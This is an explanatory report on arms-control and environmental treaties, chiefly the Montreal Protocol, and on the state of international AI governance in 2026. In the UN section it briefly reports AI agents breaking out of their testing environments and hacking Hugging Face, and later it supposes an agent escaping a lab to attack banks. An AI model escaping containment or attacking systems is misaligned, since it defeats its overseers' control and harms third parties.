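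The landmine ban also seems to have influenced some states outside it. Legal exports of these mines almost stopped, and for many years the United States neither exported them nor, with one small exception, used them. But Russia has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine and used cluster munitions there. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions from 2023 and agreed to send mines in 2024. Annual casualties were above 6,000 again by 2024.

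A ban agreed outside the forum can also make a weaker agreement inside it harder to reach. In 2011 the United States backed a protocol to the Convention that would have prohibited only older cluster munitions but would have covered large stockpiles in countries that had rejected the full ban. About 50 governments opposed it, mostly because they feared it would make newer cluster munitions seem acceptable, and the protocol failed for lack of consensus.

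In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced that they were leaving the landmine treaty. All five border Russia, which had never joined, and they wanted to be able to lay mines along their borders to defend against an invasion. Lithuania had already left the cluster munition treaty in March. In the enforcement game, a state that complies while its neighbour doesn't gets the worst payoff, 0, and can raise it to 1 by giving up the rule. The five governments had accepted this risk when a Russian attack seemed unlikely. Norway also borders Russia but decided to stay, so sharing that border doesn't fully explain the decision to leave.

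The states that withdrew at least did so openly. The treaty requires six months' notice, and a state at war cannot leave until the war is over. Ukraine, which was at war and so could not leave, announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty does not provide for suspension.

A separate treaty on autonomous weapons would probably start with the same gap. Japan has said it does not intend to build lethal weapons that operate with no human involvement. But in 2024 it told the UN that it wanted effective rules involving the states with advanced technology, and that it did not want a binding text. Its neighbours' positions help to explain why, since Russia and North Korea voted against the 2026 resolution and China abstained. A treaty made without them could restrict Japan without restricting their weapons.

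Stigma may also work less well against autonomous weapons than it did against mines. Anyone could recognise a mine, and campaigners could point to people injured by mines years after a war had ended. With an autonomous weapon, a victim's family may never learn whether a person or a program chose the target. Armies would also find autonomy harder to give up than mines if it turns out to decide battles.

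### The ban on blinding lasers

The consensus rule has not always prevented a ban. In October 1995, at a review conference in Vienna, the parties to the Convention adopted a protocol prohibiting laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army was known to have used them in war. China had offered such a weapon for sale that year, and the United States was developing lasers that could damage soldiers' eyes. The protocol took effect in July 1998 and had 111 parties by May 2026.

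The protocol on blinding lasers passed mainly because it was narrow. It covers only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye or to eyes with ordinary glasses. Armies kept the lasers they relied on for measuring distances and guiding bombs, as well as those that temporarily dazzle people or disable sensors. The protocol also doesn't prohibit blinding someone as a side effect of lawful laser use. It bans the use and transfer of the weapons but not their production, and it doesn't provide for inspections.

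Governments also had reason to fear blinding lasers, which could be small and cheap, so other armies or terrorists might soon have used them against a rich country's pilots. The ICRC had spent several years gathering medical and military evidence, and Sweden had pressed for a ban. In September 1995, shortly before the conference, the Pentagon renounced lasers designed to blind people permanently, and it then cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that was close to production. With the United States in favour and little at stake for anyone else, the incentives were more like those in a coordination problem than in an arms race.

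Autonomy is different because armies want it in many weapons. Governments may therefore find it easier to agree on narrow cases. In November 2024, for example, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. For the new mandate, the ICRC has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour their users cannot predict. Of the two, the ban on unpredictable weapons is more like the laser protocol, because few commanders want a weapon that might attack their own troops. The ICRC says this ban had wide support in the expert group but was left out of the September text.

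## When treaties work

Governments gave up blinding lasers easily because few armies wanted them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 was more demanding. It committed countries to cut chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators, air conditioners, insulating foam and spray cans, because CFCs destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified the treaty, and countries have phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30*. In 2022 a UN-backed scientific panel expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

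### From spray cans to a treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would break down ozone. Less ozone would mean more skin cancer. Americans soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. The United States accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use in the mid-1970s, and in 1978 it banned most sprays that contained CFCs.

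European governments thought the evidence was too weak to justify the cost. Britain exported CFCs, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the largest producers. In 1983 the United States, which had already banned CFC sprays, asked other countries to do the same. This would have cost Americans almost nothing, and the talks stalled.

In 1985 scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957. The following year American CFC producers, led by DuPont, the largest in the world, dropped their opposition to international limits. They had made progress on substitutes and probably hoped to sell them abroad. DuPont also warned that if only some countries phased out CFCs, production would move to the others. Since a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, organised resistance weakened considerably once they saw a market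 in the replacements.

More than sixty countries met in Montreal in September 1987. The United States had proposed a 95% cut in CFCs, and the Europeans had proposed a freeze. The countries settled on halving CFCs by 1998 and, from 1992, freezing halons, which are used in fire extinguishers.

### What the United States stood to gain

President Reagan's advisers disagreed about the treaty until a cost-benefit study found that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of controls. The table gives estimates from the US Environmental Protection Agency, with money in billions of 1985 dollars. The economist Scott Barrett published the estimates in a book, and *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) reproduces them.

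| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs to the United States | – | 21 | 21 |
| Ozone lost by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone lost by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

The agency expected most of the treaty's benefits to come from preventing skin cancer deaths up to 2165, so the total depends on how much a government values lives more than a century ahead. But even the benefits of acting alone were 65 times the costs, so the conclusion could hold even if the agency was badly wrong. A rough estimate for the whole world, based on a Canadian study from 1997, puts the benefits at about $1.1 trillion and the costs at $235 billion. This estimate only runs to 2060, which helps to explain why the world's benefits are smaller than the American ones.

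Sunstein concludes that the ozone problem was not a prisoner's dilemma, because the United States and some other countries would have gained from cutting CFCs even if nobody else had. This explains well why Americans pushed for the treaty, but the last row of the table shows why they needed other countries to join. By 2100, growing emissions elsewhere would have cancelled almost everything the United States achieved alone. Many of those emissions would have come from developing countries, where people were starting to buy refrigerators. These countries had less reason to act, partly because ozone loss causes skin cancer mainly in people with light skin.

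### How the treaty made staying out costly

*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that an effective environmental treaty must attract members, get them to comply, and require large changes in what they do. Any two of these are easy to achieve without the third. Barrett thinks the Montreal Protocol achieved all three because of its terms as well as the favourable economics.

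The treaty limits both each country's production of CFCs and its consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. A country therefore cannot close its factories and import the same chemicals instead. The cuts are permanent and apply to poor countries too, after a delay of about ten years. Parties may not trade with non-parties in CFCs or in products that contain them, such as refrigerators. Governments also considered banning products that are made with CFCs but don't contain them, which experts found impractical.

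A small example shows how such a ban changes a state's choice. Suppose ten identical states must each decide whether to give up CFCs. Doing so costs a state 2.5 and brings a benefit of 1 to every state, including itself. If all ten do it, each gains 7.5 overall. But whatever the others do, a state is 1.5 better off keeping CFCs, so this is a ten-player prisoner's dilemma.

A small group could still cooperate. Three states that give up CFCs together gain 0.5 each, and none of them would leave, because the other two would then no longer find the cuts worthwhile. A fourth state would gain 1.5 by joining but 3 by staying out and benefiting from the three members' cuts, so without further incentives the treaty stops at three members.

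Now suppose that members refuse to trade with non-members, and that both states lose 0.4 from each broken trading relationship. The table leaves out the benefit of other states' cuts, because a state gets this whether or not it joins.

| Other states that have joined | Loss from joining | Loss from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 3.6 |

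Among ten states, once seven of the other nine have joined a treaty, staying out is the worse choice. Barrett (2000) points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that joining has then become a coordination problem. The treaty is stable with either no members or all ten. The Montreal Protocol reduced the risk of ending up with too few members by taking effect only after ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption of the substances it controlled.

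In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol added a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of compliance. By 2009 rich countries had contributed more than $2.5 billion to it. In the example, if other states covered a state's net cost of 1.5, it would join after five states had joined instead of seven. The payments also made the trade ban easier to defend. Without them, a poor country would have had to choose between paying for cuts it had little interest in and losing its trade. TRIPS also made refusal costly, but it had no fund to compensate technology importers for their losses.

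India at first refused to join the treaty and planned to make more CFCs. It changed its mind in 1992, after the treaty had shrunk its potential export market and rich countries had promised to pay, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

### Why other countries believed the threat

Barrett argues that the threat to ban trade with countries outside the treaty was credible, even though a ban would also hurt the parties, because they had their own reason to carry it out. If they had cut production while still buying from outsiders, factories would have moved abroad, and the parties would have paid for cuts that did little for the ozone layer. The ban prevented this. Barrett writes that the parties never had to use it, because the threat was enough.

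Threats of this kind are harder to make credible than the two-state formula for deterring a cheat implies. Barrett argues that a group of three or more states may do better to renegotiate after one of them cheats than to carry out a punishment that hurts them all. He adds that cooperation is often hardest where it would bring the largest gains, because deterring free riders then takes penalties too severe for anyone to impose.

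He also thinks a treaty that can keep states from leaving can usually make them comply. A party may lawfully leave after giving notice, and the worst it can do by cheating is behave as if it had left. If the penalty for being outside the treaty is large enough to keep states from leaving, smaller penalties will deter smaller violations.

Russia tested this in 1995, when it said it could not stop making CFCs on time. The other parties threatened, more or less implicitly, to restrict its trade, and foreign donors paid to close its factories, which shut at the end of 2000. Barrett counts this as a success for the treaty, but Victor (2000) gives the treaty less credit, writing that its own enforcement process had handled only relatively minor violations.

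Barrett calls the starting conditions for the Montreal Protocol "unusually favourable". Ozone loss harmed every country, substitutes were fairly cheap, and the firms that sold CFCs were well placed to sell the replacements. Customs officers can also recognise a refrigerator that contains CFCs. An import ban based on greenhouse gas emissions would be much harder to enforce, because two identical steel bars may have caused very different emissions depending on where the factory got its electricity.

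### Tightening the limits without a new treaty

The parties soon went beyond the 50% cut agreed in 1987. In 1990 they decided to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to the start of 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

The parties could move this quickly because the treaty lets them adjust the limits on any chemical it already covers. They try to reach consensus first. If they fail, a two-thirds vote is enough, as long as it includes a majority of both the developing and the developed countries. The change then binds every party after six months, without ratification. In practice the parties have relied on consensus, but a government that objects knows that the others could outvote it. India did not face that risk when it blocked agreements at the WTO. A government that objects could leave the treaty, but it would then face the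 trade ban.

To cover a new chemical, the parties still need an amendment and ratifications. By 1998 they had adjusted or amended the treaty seven times.

Before each change, the parties take advice from a panel of people who work in the industries concerned, set their technical standards or regulate them. Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, thinks this encourages invention, because a company that develops a good substitute can expect the parties to phase out the older chemical sooner. The pamphlet also proposed controlling hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs in many products. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer, but they trap a lot of heat. In 2016 the parties agreed to phase them down, in an amendment that more than 160 of them have ratified.

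The Collingridge dilemma was less of a problem here because the parties did not need to know in 1987 how deep the cuts would eventually need to be. They could start with a moderate cut and deepen it as the science and the substitutes improved.

### The CFC-11 emissions from China

By 2010 countries reported making almost no CFC-11, a chemical used mainly to produce insulating foam. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that someone was probably still making it. After 2012 the amount in the atmosphere had fallen only about half as fast as before. They estimated that emissions had risen by around 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%. Concentrations had risen in the northern hemisphere relative to the southern one, and air reaching their station in Hawaii suggested a source in eastern Asia.

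Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, said that 18 Chinese companies had admitted to using CFC-11 in foam. It was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues located much of the source in 2019 using measurements from two islands downwind of China, Jeju in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. When the concentration at a station jumped, they used weather models to work out where the air had come from. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly in the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This rise accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. The stations were too few and too far apart to find the rest.

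China inspected foam makers, closed some illegal producers and promised to build its own monitoring network. Its inspectors found far less CFC-11 than the atmospheric measurements implied. But in 2021 two further studies in *Nature* found that global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, and that emissions from eastern China had returned to their earlier level.

Scientists thus caught a violation and helped to stop it without entering the country where it happened. Air samples also avoid the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe, because they reveal nothing of military value. The first report came about six years after the emissions began, but the delay did limited damage because the ozone layer changes slowly.

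The episode is weaker evidence about how to deter a government that wants to cheat. The companies were breaking Chinese law, and Beijing had little to gain from protecting them. The parties never had to decide whether to restrict trade with a country as large as China.

### What 224 studies found

The Montreal Protocol is only one treaty, and people often choose it as an example because it worked. Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022) studied treaties more broadly in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They collected every statistical study they could find of the effects of a treaty among more than two countries, 224 in all, and pooled the results of the 82 that used better methods. They had published their plan beforehand, in *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, which made it harder to choose a method that suited the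 results.

They sorted the treaties into six groups: environment, human rights, humanitarian law, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance. Only those on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* (Poirier and Hoffman), a summary for policymakers by two of the researchers, adds that some treaties may have done harm. The worst results were for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which studies associated with more child labour, whereas they associated GATT, a trade agreement, with less.

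In the five groups outside trade and finance, the researchers found that enforcement provisions, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were associated with better results, while procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not. Treaties negotiated among many countries also tended to have weaker effects than those negotiated among few, possibly because drafters had to satisfy more governments.

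Effects looked larger when studies measured them from signature than from ratification or entry into force. Hoffman and his colleagues suggest this is because governments influence one another during negotiations. Another possible reason is that governments often change their policies before they ratify, as many did with CFCs, so a study that starts at ratification would miss the change.

There are two reasons to be careful with these findings. First, an average close to zero could combine a few successes with many disappointments, so it does not show that every treaty in a group failed. Second, the researchers converted all the outcomes into Z-statistics so that they could compare ones as different as pollution and child labour. A Z-statistic divides an estimated effect by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, so it partly measures how precise a study was. A treaty that cuts pollution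 by 2%, with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, scores 4, while one that cuts it by 20%, with a standard error of 10 percentage points, scores only 2.

The result on enforcement is consistent with the Montreal Protocol, but it doesn't prove that adding penalties would improve another treaty, because governments may accept penalties mainly when they already intend to comply. Barrett warns that less willing parties may respond to added penalties by weakening the treaty's obligations so that nobody is penalized.

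Human rights treaties show how hard it is to measure such effects. Early research found that governments that joined them often treated their citizens worse than governments that did not. According to Washington Monthly, the political scientist Yonatan Lupu argued that this probably reflected which states chose to join rather than what the treaties did. Emily Hencken Ritter thinks the treaties do work, and work best against the most repressive governments, according to *Human rights treaties benefit the world's most oppressed* (Entman, 2019). But *Treaties and Human Rights* (Chilton and Posner, 2018) argues that the more positive studies may have mistaken long-term trends for the effects of ratification. K4D's *Drivers of Compliance with International Human Rights Treaties* (2021) notes that case studies tend to be more favourable than statistical studies, but less systematic.

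### High compliance and modest demands

States comply with most of their treaties most of the time. In the 1990s the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes took this to mean that penalties were rarely needed, and that most violations came from unclear rules or a lack of capacity. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom disagreed in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that compliance was high, but argued that this was often because treaties required states to do little more than they would have done anyway.

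The depth of cooperation is the difference between what a treaty requires and what a state would do without it. A deeper treaty brings larger gains, but it usually also makes cheating more tempting, so it needs stronger enforcement. In the earlier example, the other side had to discover cheating within six periods to deter it. Suppose a shallower treaty pays only 1.75 for cheating and 1.5 for complying, with everything else unchanged. Detection within ten periods is then enough, but each state gains only 0.5 per period from cooperating instead of 2. An observer who measured only compliance would think the shallow treaty was better.

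The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gases in rich countries, fits this argument. Ukraine had agreed to keep its emissions at or below their 1990 level. It complied without doing anything, because its economy had shrunk so much that by 2006 its emissions were more than 50% below that level. Canada, which would have had to make real cuts, was 28% above its target in 2006. A country that missed its target faced a stricter limit in the next period, but it could escape this penalty by refusing to take part. Canada withdrew from the treaty in 2012.

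It is less clear how much the Montreal Protocol changed what countries did. Sunstein notes that many countries cut CFCs earlier and further than the treaty required, which might mean that they would have done so anyway. But they might also have cut early because they knew that limits were coming. The treaty certainly changed what India did, since India gave up a planned expansion.

Barrett agrees that weak obligations can explain good compliance, but thinks both sides of this debate neglected participation. A treaty can have perfect compliance because the states that would have broken it never joined.

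### The treaties nobody signed

Samples of treaties leave out the talks that failed. Suppose governments try to write 100 treaties. Sixty attempts fail, 30 produce treaties that require nothing new, and ten produce demanding treaties. Seven of the demanding treaties change what states do, and states break the other three. Researchers who look only at the 40 finished treaties will find that states complied with 37 of them, or more than 90%, and that seven, or 18%, changed what states did. Those seven are only 7% of all the attempts.

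Hoffman and his colleagues could include only treaties that existed and that someone had studied, so their results don't show how often governments fail to agree on a treaty. Researchers also prefer to study treaties that are controversial or have good data, and 224 studies can cover only a tiny fraction of the more than 250,000 treaties that exist.

Case histories can mislead in the other direction, by making agreement between governments look rarer than it is, especially on problems of coordination. The biological weapons protocol, the pandemic annex and the talks on autonomous weapons are well documented partly because they went badly. Few people write about the agreements that let phones work abroad or aircraft use the same signals everywhere, because these cause little trouble.

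The date a study ends also matters. Fearon's advice to follow an issue over many years would have been useful for ozone. International efforts to control CFCs had achieved very little by 1984, ten years after Molina and Rowland's warning, so a researcher who stopped then would have recorded a failure.

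## What governments have agreed on advanced AI so far

Governments have written one treaty on AI, which is mainly about human rights, and a series of non-binding declarations. The United States and China have also agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents. There is no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. As of December 2026, no forum had opened negotiations on binding limits to frontier AI.

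| Instrument | Who has accepted it | What it commits them to | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe Framework Convention (2024) | Binds only states that ratify | Protecting rights when public bodies use AI | Reports to the other parties |
| Summit declarations (2023–2026) | From 28 to more than 80 countries | Shared aims, no legal duties | None |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | Open to all UN members | Nothing | None |
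| World AI organisation (proposed by China in 2025) | States that choose to join | Cooperation and common standards | None proposed |
| US-China incident channel (2026) | The two governments | Warning each other of serious incidents | None announced |

### One treaty, with wide exemptions

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. The EU and eleven countries outside the organisation, including the United States, Canada and Japan, helped write it, but China did not.

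A party to the treaty must make sure that its public authorities use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For example, it must assess the risks of AI systems and give people a way to complain if a system violates their rights. It must also consider whether to ban or suspend particular uses, but it decides for itself which uses are unacceptable.

Negotiators disagreed over how the treaty should apply to private companies. The United States wanted each government to choose whether to cover them, while the EU wanted companies and public bodies to have the same duties. The final text lets a party either apply the treaty's obligations to companies or deal with the risks they create in some other way. Negotiators handled this distributional problem by leaving the disputed part to each country, much as they later did in the Riyadh treaty on designs.

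The treaty's exemptions matter more for frontier AI. The treaty does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to work that protects their national security. It also mostly exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could affect people's rights. A company could therefore train an extremely powerful model, and an intelligence agency could use it, without breaking the treaty.

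Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, parties report on what they have done. They settle disputes by negotiation, and the Convention sets no penalties. Hoffman and his colleagues found that oversight and transparency procedures of this kind were not associated with better results in other treaties. The Convention also requires independent supervision at home, which may be more effective.

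The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU were among the first to sign the Council of Europe's AI treaty, in Vilnius in September 2024. Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in early 2025. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and it had none a year after it opened for signature. The United States signed under President Biden and is unlikely to ratify under President Trump, whose administration opposes international regulation of AI.

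### The summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

In November 2023 Britain hosted governments and AI companies at Bletchley Park, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories promised to cooperate on understanding the risks but did not say what they would do if the risks proved unacceptable.

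The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, came closest to discussing limits. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on identifying the point at which a model's risks would become severe. China attended but did not sign. Sixteen companies, including one from China, went further and promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below a threshold. But each company would choose its own threshold, and no government could punish a company for ignoring it.

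About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025 that was mostly about making AI open, inclusive and sustainable. The United States and Britain declined to sign. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that too much regulation could kill the AI industry. The British government instead objected that the text was vague about global governance and contained too little on national security.

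More than 80 countries, this time including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed the declaration at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. It dealt mainly with spreading the benefits of AI, and its commitments were voluntary. The number of countries endorsing had roughly tripled since the Bletchley Park summit, while the declarations had moved away from catastrophic risk. Each of the four hosts chose its own theme, so this shift was not simply governments weakening a single text. Still, Downs and his co-authors would expect this pattern, since governments give up nothing by endorsing a declaration that doesn't require them to do anything.

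### The UN's panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to assess the evidence on AI, and a yearly Global Dialogue where governments and others discuss how to govern AI. Both cover only non-military uses. The panel's reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. Governments held the first Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026 and will hold the second in New York in 2027. The chairs of each Dialogue summarise the discussion, so governments do not have to agree on a text.

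The United States objected even to this panel. The UN General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

The panel has been fairly quick. In July 2026 AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, reports that the panel had published a brief on the incident by the time the Assembly opened in September. But governments have not agreed any limits on AI that they could tighten in response to the panel's advice. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, who also rely on expert advice, can tighten that treaty's limits by a two-thirds vote.

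Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 speeches in the Assembly's general debate that month. Four years earlier, only five delegations had mentioned it. On 23 September France convened the Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that AI was making expertise in cyber, biological and chemical weapons more accessible, which would make it a matter of international security. The American science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

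The Security Council is the one UN body that could bind every country without a treaty. In 2004, it ordered all states to outlaw helping terrorists acquire weapons of mass destruction. But the United States and China can each veto its decisions, and the September meeting was only a briefing.

### China's proposed organisation

China has proposed its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang called for it at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, where he warned that AI could become exclusive to a few countries and companies. Chinese officials suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. President Xi Jinping promoted the proposal at that year's meeting of APEC, a group of Pacific economies.

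China presented the organisation as a way to share technology, train people in developing countries and bring national standards closer together, not as a way to restrict frontier models. Common technical standards would be useful to most countries, including the United States, but the country that hosts and funds the organisation would have more influence over which standards it chose. The obstacle is therefore how the benefits would be divided, since American officials would rather spread their own standards than adopt ones written in Shanghai.

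### The American and Chinese incident channel

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept American limits on chip exports out of the discussion. China's commerce ministry described the talks as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). Officials from the two governments had met once before to discuss AI, in Geneva in May 2024, but set up nothing lasting.

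Xi then visited Washington, and both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. They published separate texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The leaders' next meeting is in Shenzhen on 19 November.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" (SI) | Artificial intelligence (AI) |
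| Next exchange after September | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Human control, Shenzhen | People must be involved in military decisions | AI must always remain under human control |
| Joint rules, Shenzhen | The leaders agreed to set safety rules together | The two countries should strengthen communication and coordination |

The White House said the U.S. and China had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). But the Chinese government kept writing "AI". In November, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), a report by its news agency, used "super intelligence" when paraphrasing Trump and "artificial intelligence" when paraphrasing Xi. The difference is harmless as long as both names cover all AI, but it could matter if one government later argued that an incident with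 an ordinary model was not an "SI incident" and so did not need reporting.

Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident, which is the larger gap. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

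Getting governments to warn each other about AI incidents is close to a coordination problem. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese banks, both governments would benefit from Beijing learning quickly that nobody had ordered the attack. But each government will share such information only if it expects the other to do the same and not to exploit the weakness revealed. A channel for warnings also helps only if the other side answers, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

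Governments agreed quickly on early warning after the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, taking five months to conclude a treaty that requires states to report accidents whose radiation could cross a border. Swedish instruments had detected Chernobyl's fallout before the Soviet Union admitted to the accident, so hiding another one looked difficult. An AI incident that stays inside a company's computers may leave no trace abroad, so a government could keep quiet about it with little risk of discovery.

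### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to share practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The plan included no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

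The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains one sentence on AI, in which Xi called on the two countries to guard against its risks and keep it under human control. The account does not mention the dialogue, the incident channel or military decisions.

The pledge on military decisions comes from Bessent, who described it to CNBC the day after the meeting, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him at greater length. Bessent said that "Humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", but added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first rule would prevent a drone from choosing its own target,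 while the second would allow it to do so as long as the attack was not a major one.

The leaders' 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons was firmer, because both governments included it in their accounts of the meeting. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a week after the Shenzhen summit, neither side had explained how the new pledge would work. In the week of the summit, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. That resistance is compatible with the pledge if the pledge is only political. A binding version of the pledge would be hard to enforce, since neither army could see whether the other had left a person in charge.

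Trump also told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed to set AI safety rules together, according to *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) described the result as "minimum guardrails" but gave no details. It also reported that the United States had tightened restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting.

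### What each side wants

The United States wants to keep its lead in AI. In May 2026 Bessent said he did not think there would be talks with China on AI if China were ahead, and that Washington would build American practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world". The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports his remarks. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead. At APEC in November he said the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His administration prefers direct talks with China, where it can limit the subjects discussed and cannot be outvoted.

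China wants rules that it has helped to write. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that in October Foreign Minister Wang Yi proposed that China and the United States "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards". Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) reports that his ministry also wants the UN to have the central role. The UN suits China because developing countries have most of the votes there, and many of them share its objections to American export controls. A limit agreed now could leave China permanently behind, so it would probably want better access to chips in return for accepting one.

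The EU already has binding rules of its own. Under its AI Act, companies that sell the most powerful models in Europe must assess and reduce serious risks, and they can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide turnover if they don't. The law presumes that a model carries such risks if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. European governments would gain from similar rules elsewhere, because their companies would be at less of a disadvantage and their citizens would be safer from models built abroad. But the law applies only to models on the European market, and it excludes military uses.

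### Access as the price of limits

Most developing countries have had little say in any of this. In 2024 a UN advisory body looked at seven international initiatives on AI governance outside the UN and found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had joined none of them. Only seven countries, all rich, belonged to every one.

Poorer countries worry less about a future superintelligence than about being unable to use or afford AI. In July 2024, more than 140 countries co-sponsored a Chinese resolution in the UN General Assembly that called for help building AI capacity. Secretary-General António Guterres has asked for a $3 billion fund to pay for skills, data and computing power. If rich countries want a worldwide limit on frontier AI, they will probably have to offer this kind of help in return.

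The Montreal Protocol, under which rich countries paid poorer ones to give up CFCs, is a precedent for paying countries to join an AI treaty. Rich countries have a reason to pay again because data centres, like CFC factories, could move to countries outside a treaty. But few developing countries have enough computing power to train a frontier model today, so most have less bargaining power than India had over CFCs. The Gulf states are an exception because they have the money and energy to build large data centres.

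Many developers, especially in China, let anyone download their models' weights. This gives a poor country lasting access at low cost, but nobody can recall the weights if the model turns out to be dangerous. A limit on frontier AI might therefore have to restrict downloads of the most powerful models. Companies could instead offer access over the internet and switch it off if necessary. But governments that waited for vaccines while India and the United States kept supplies at home have reason to distrust that arrangement.

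### Why nobody is negotiating limits

None of these forums has both the right members and the power to act. The Council of Europe can write treaties, but China is not a member. The General Assembly could vote to open negotiations, but the United States could ignore the result. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, do meet, but they have agreed to discuss incidents and testing rather than limits on AI.

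Governments would also have to decide what to limit while the technology is changing quickly, and they have no agreed way to check whether a rival has stopped. As with autonomous weapons, fear of cheating may be why negotiations have not begun.

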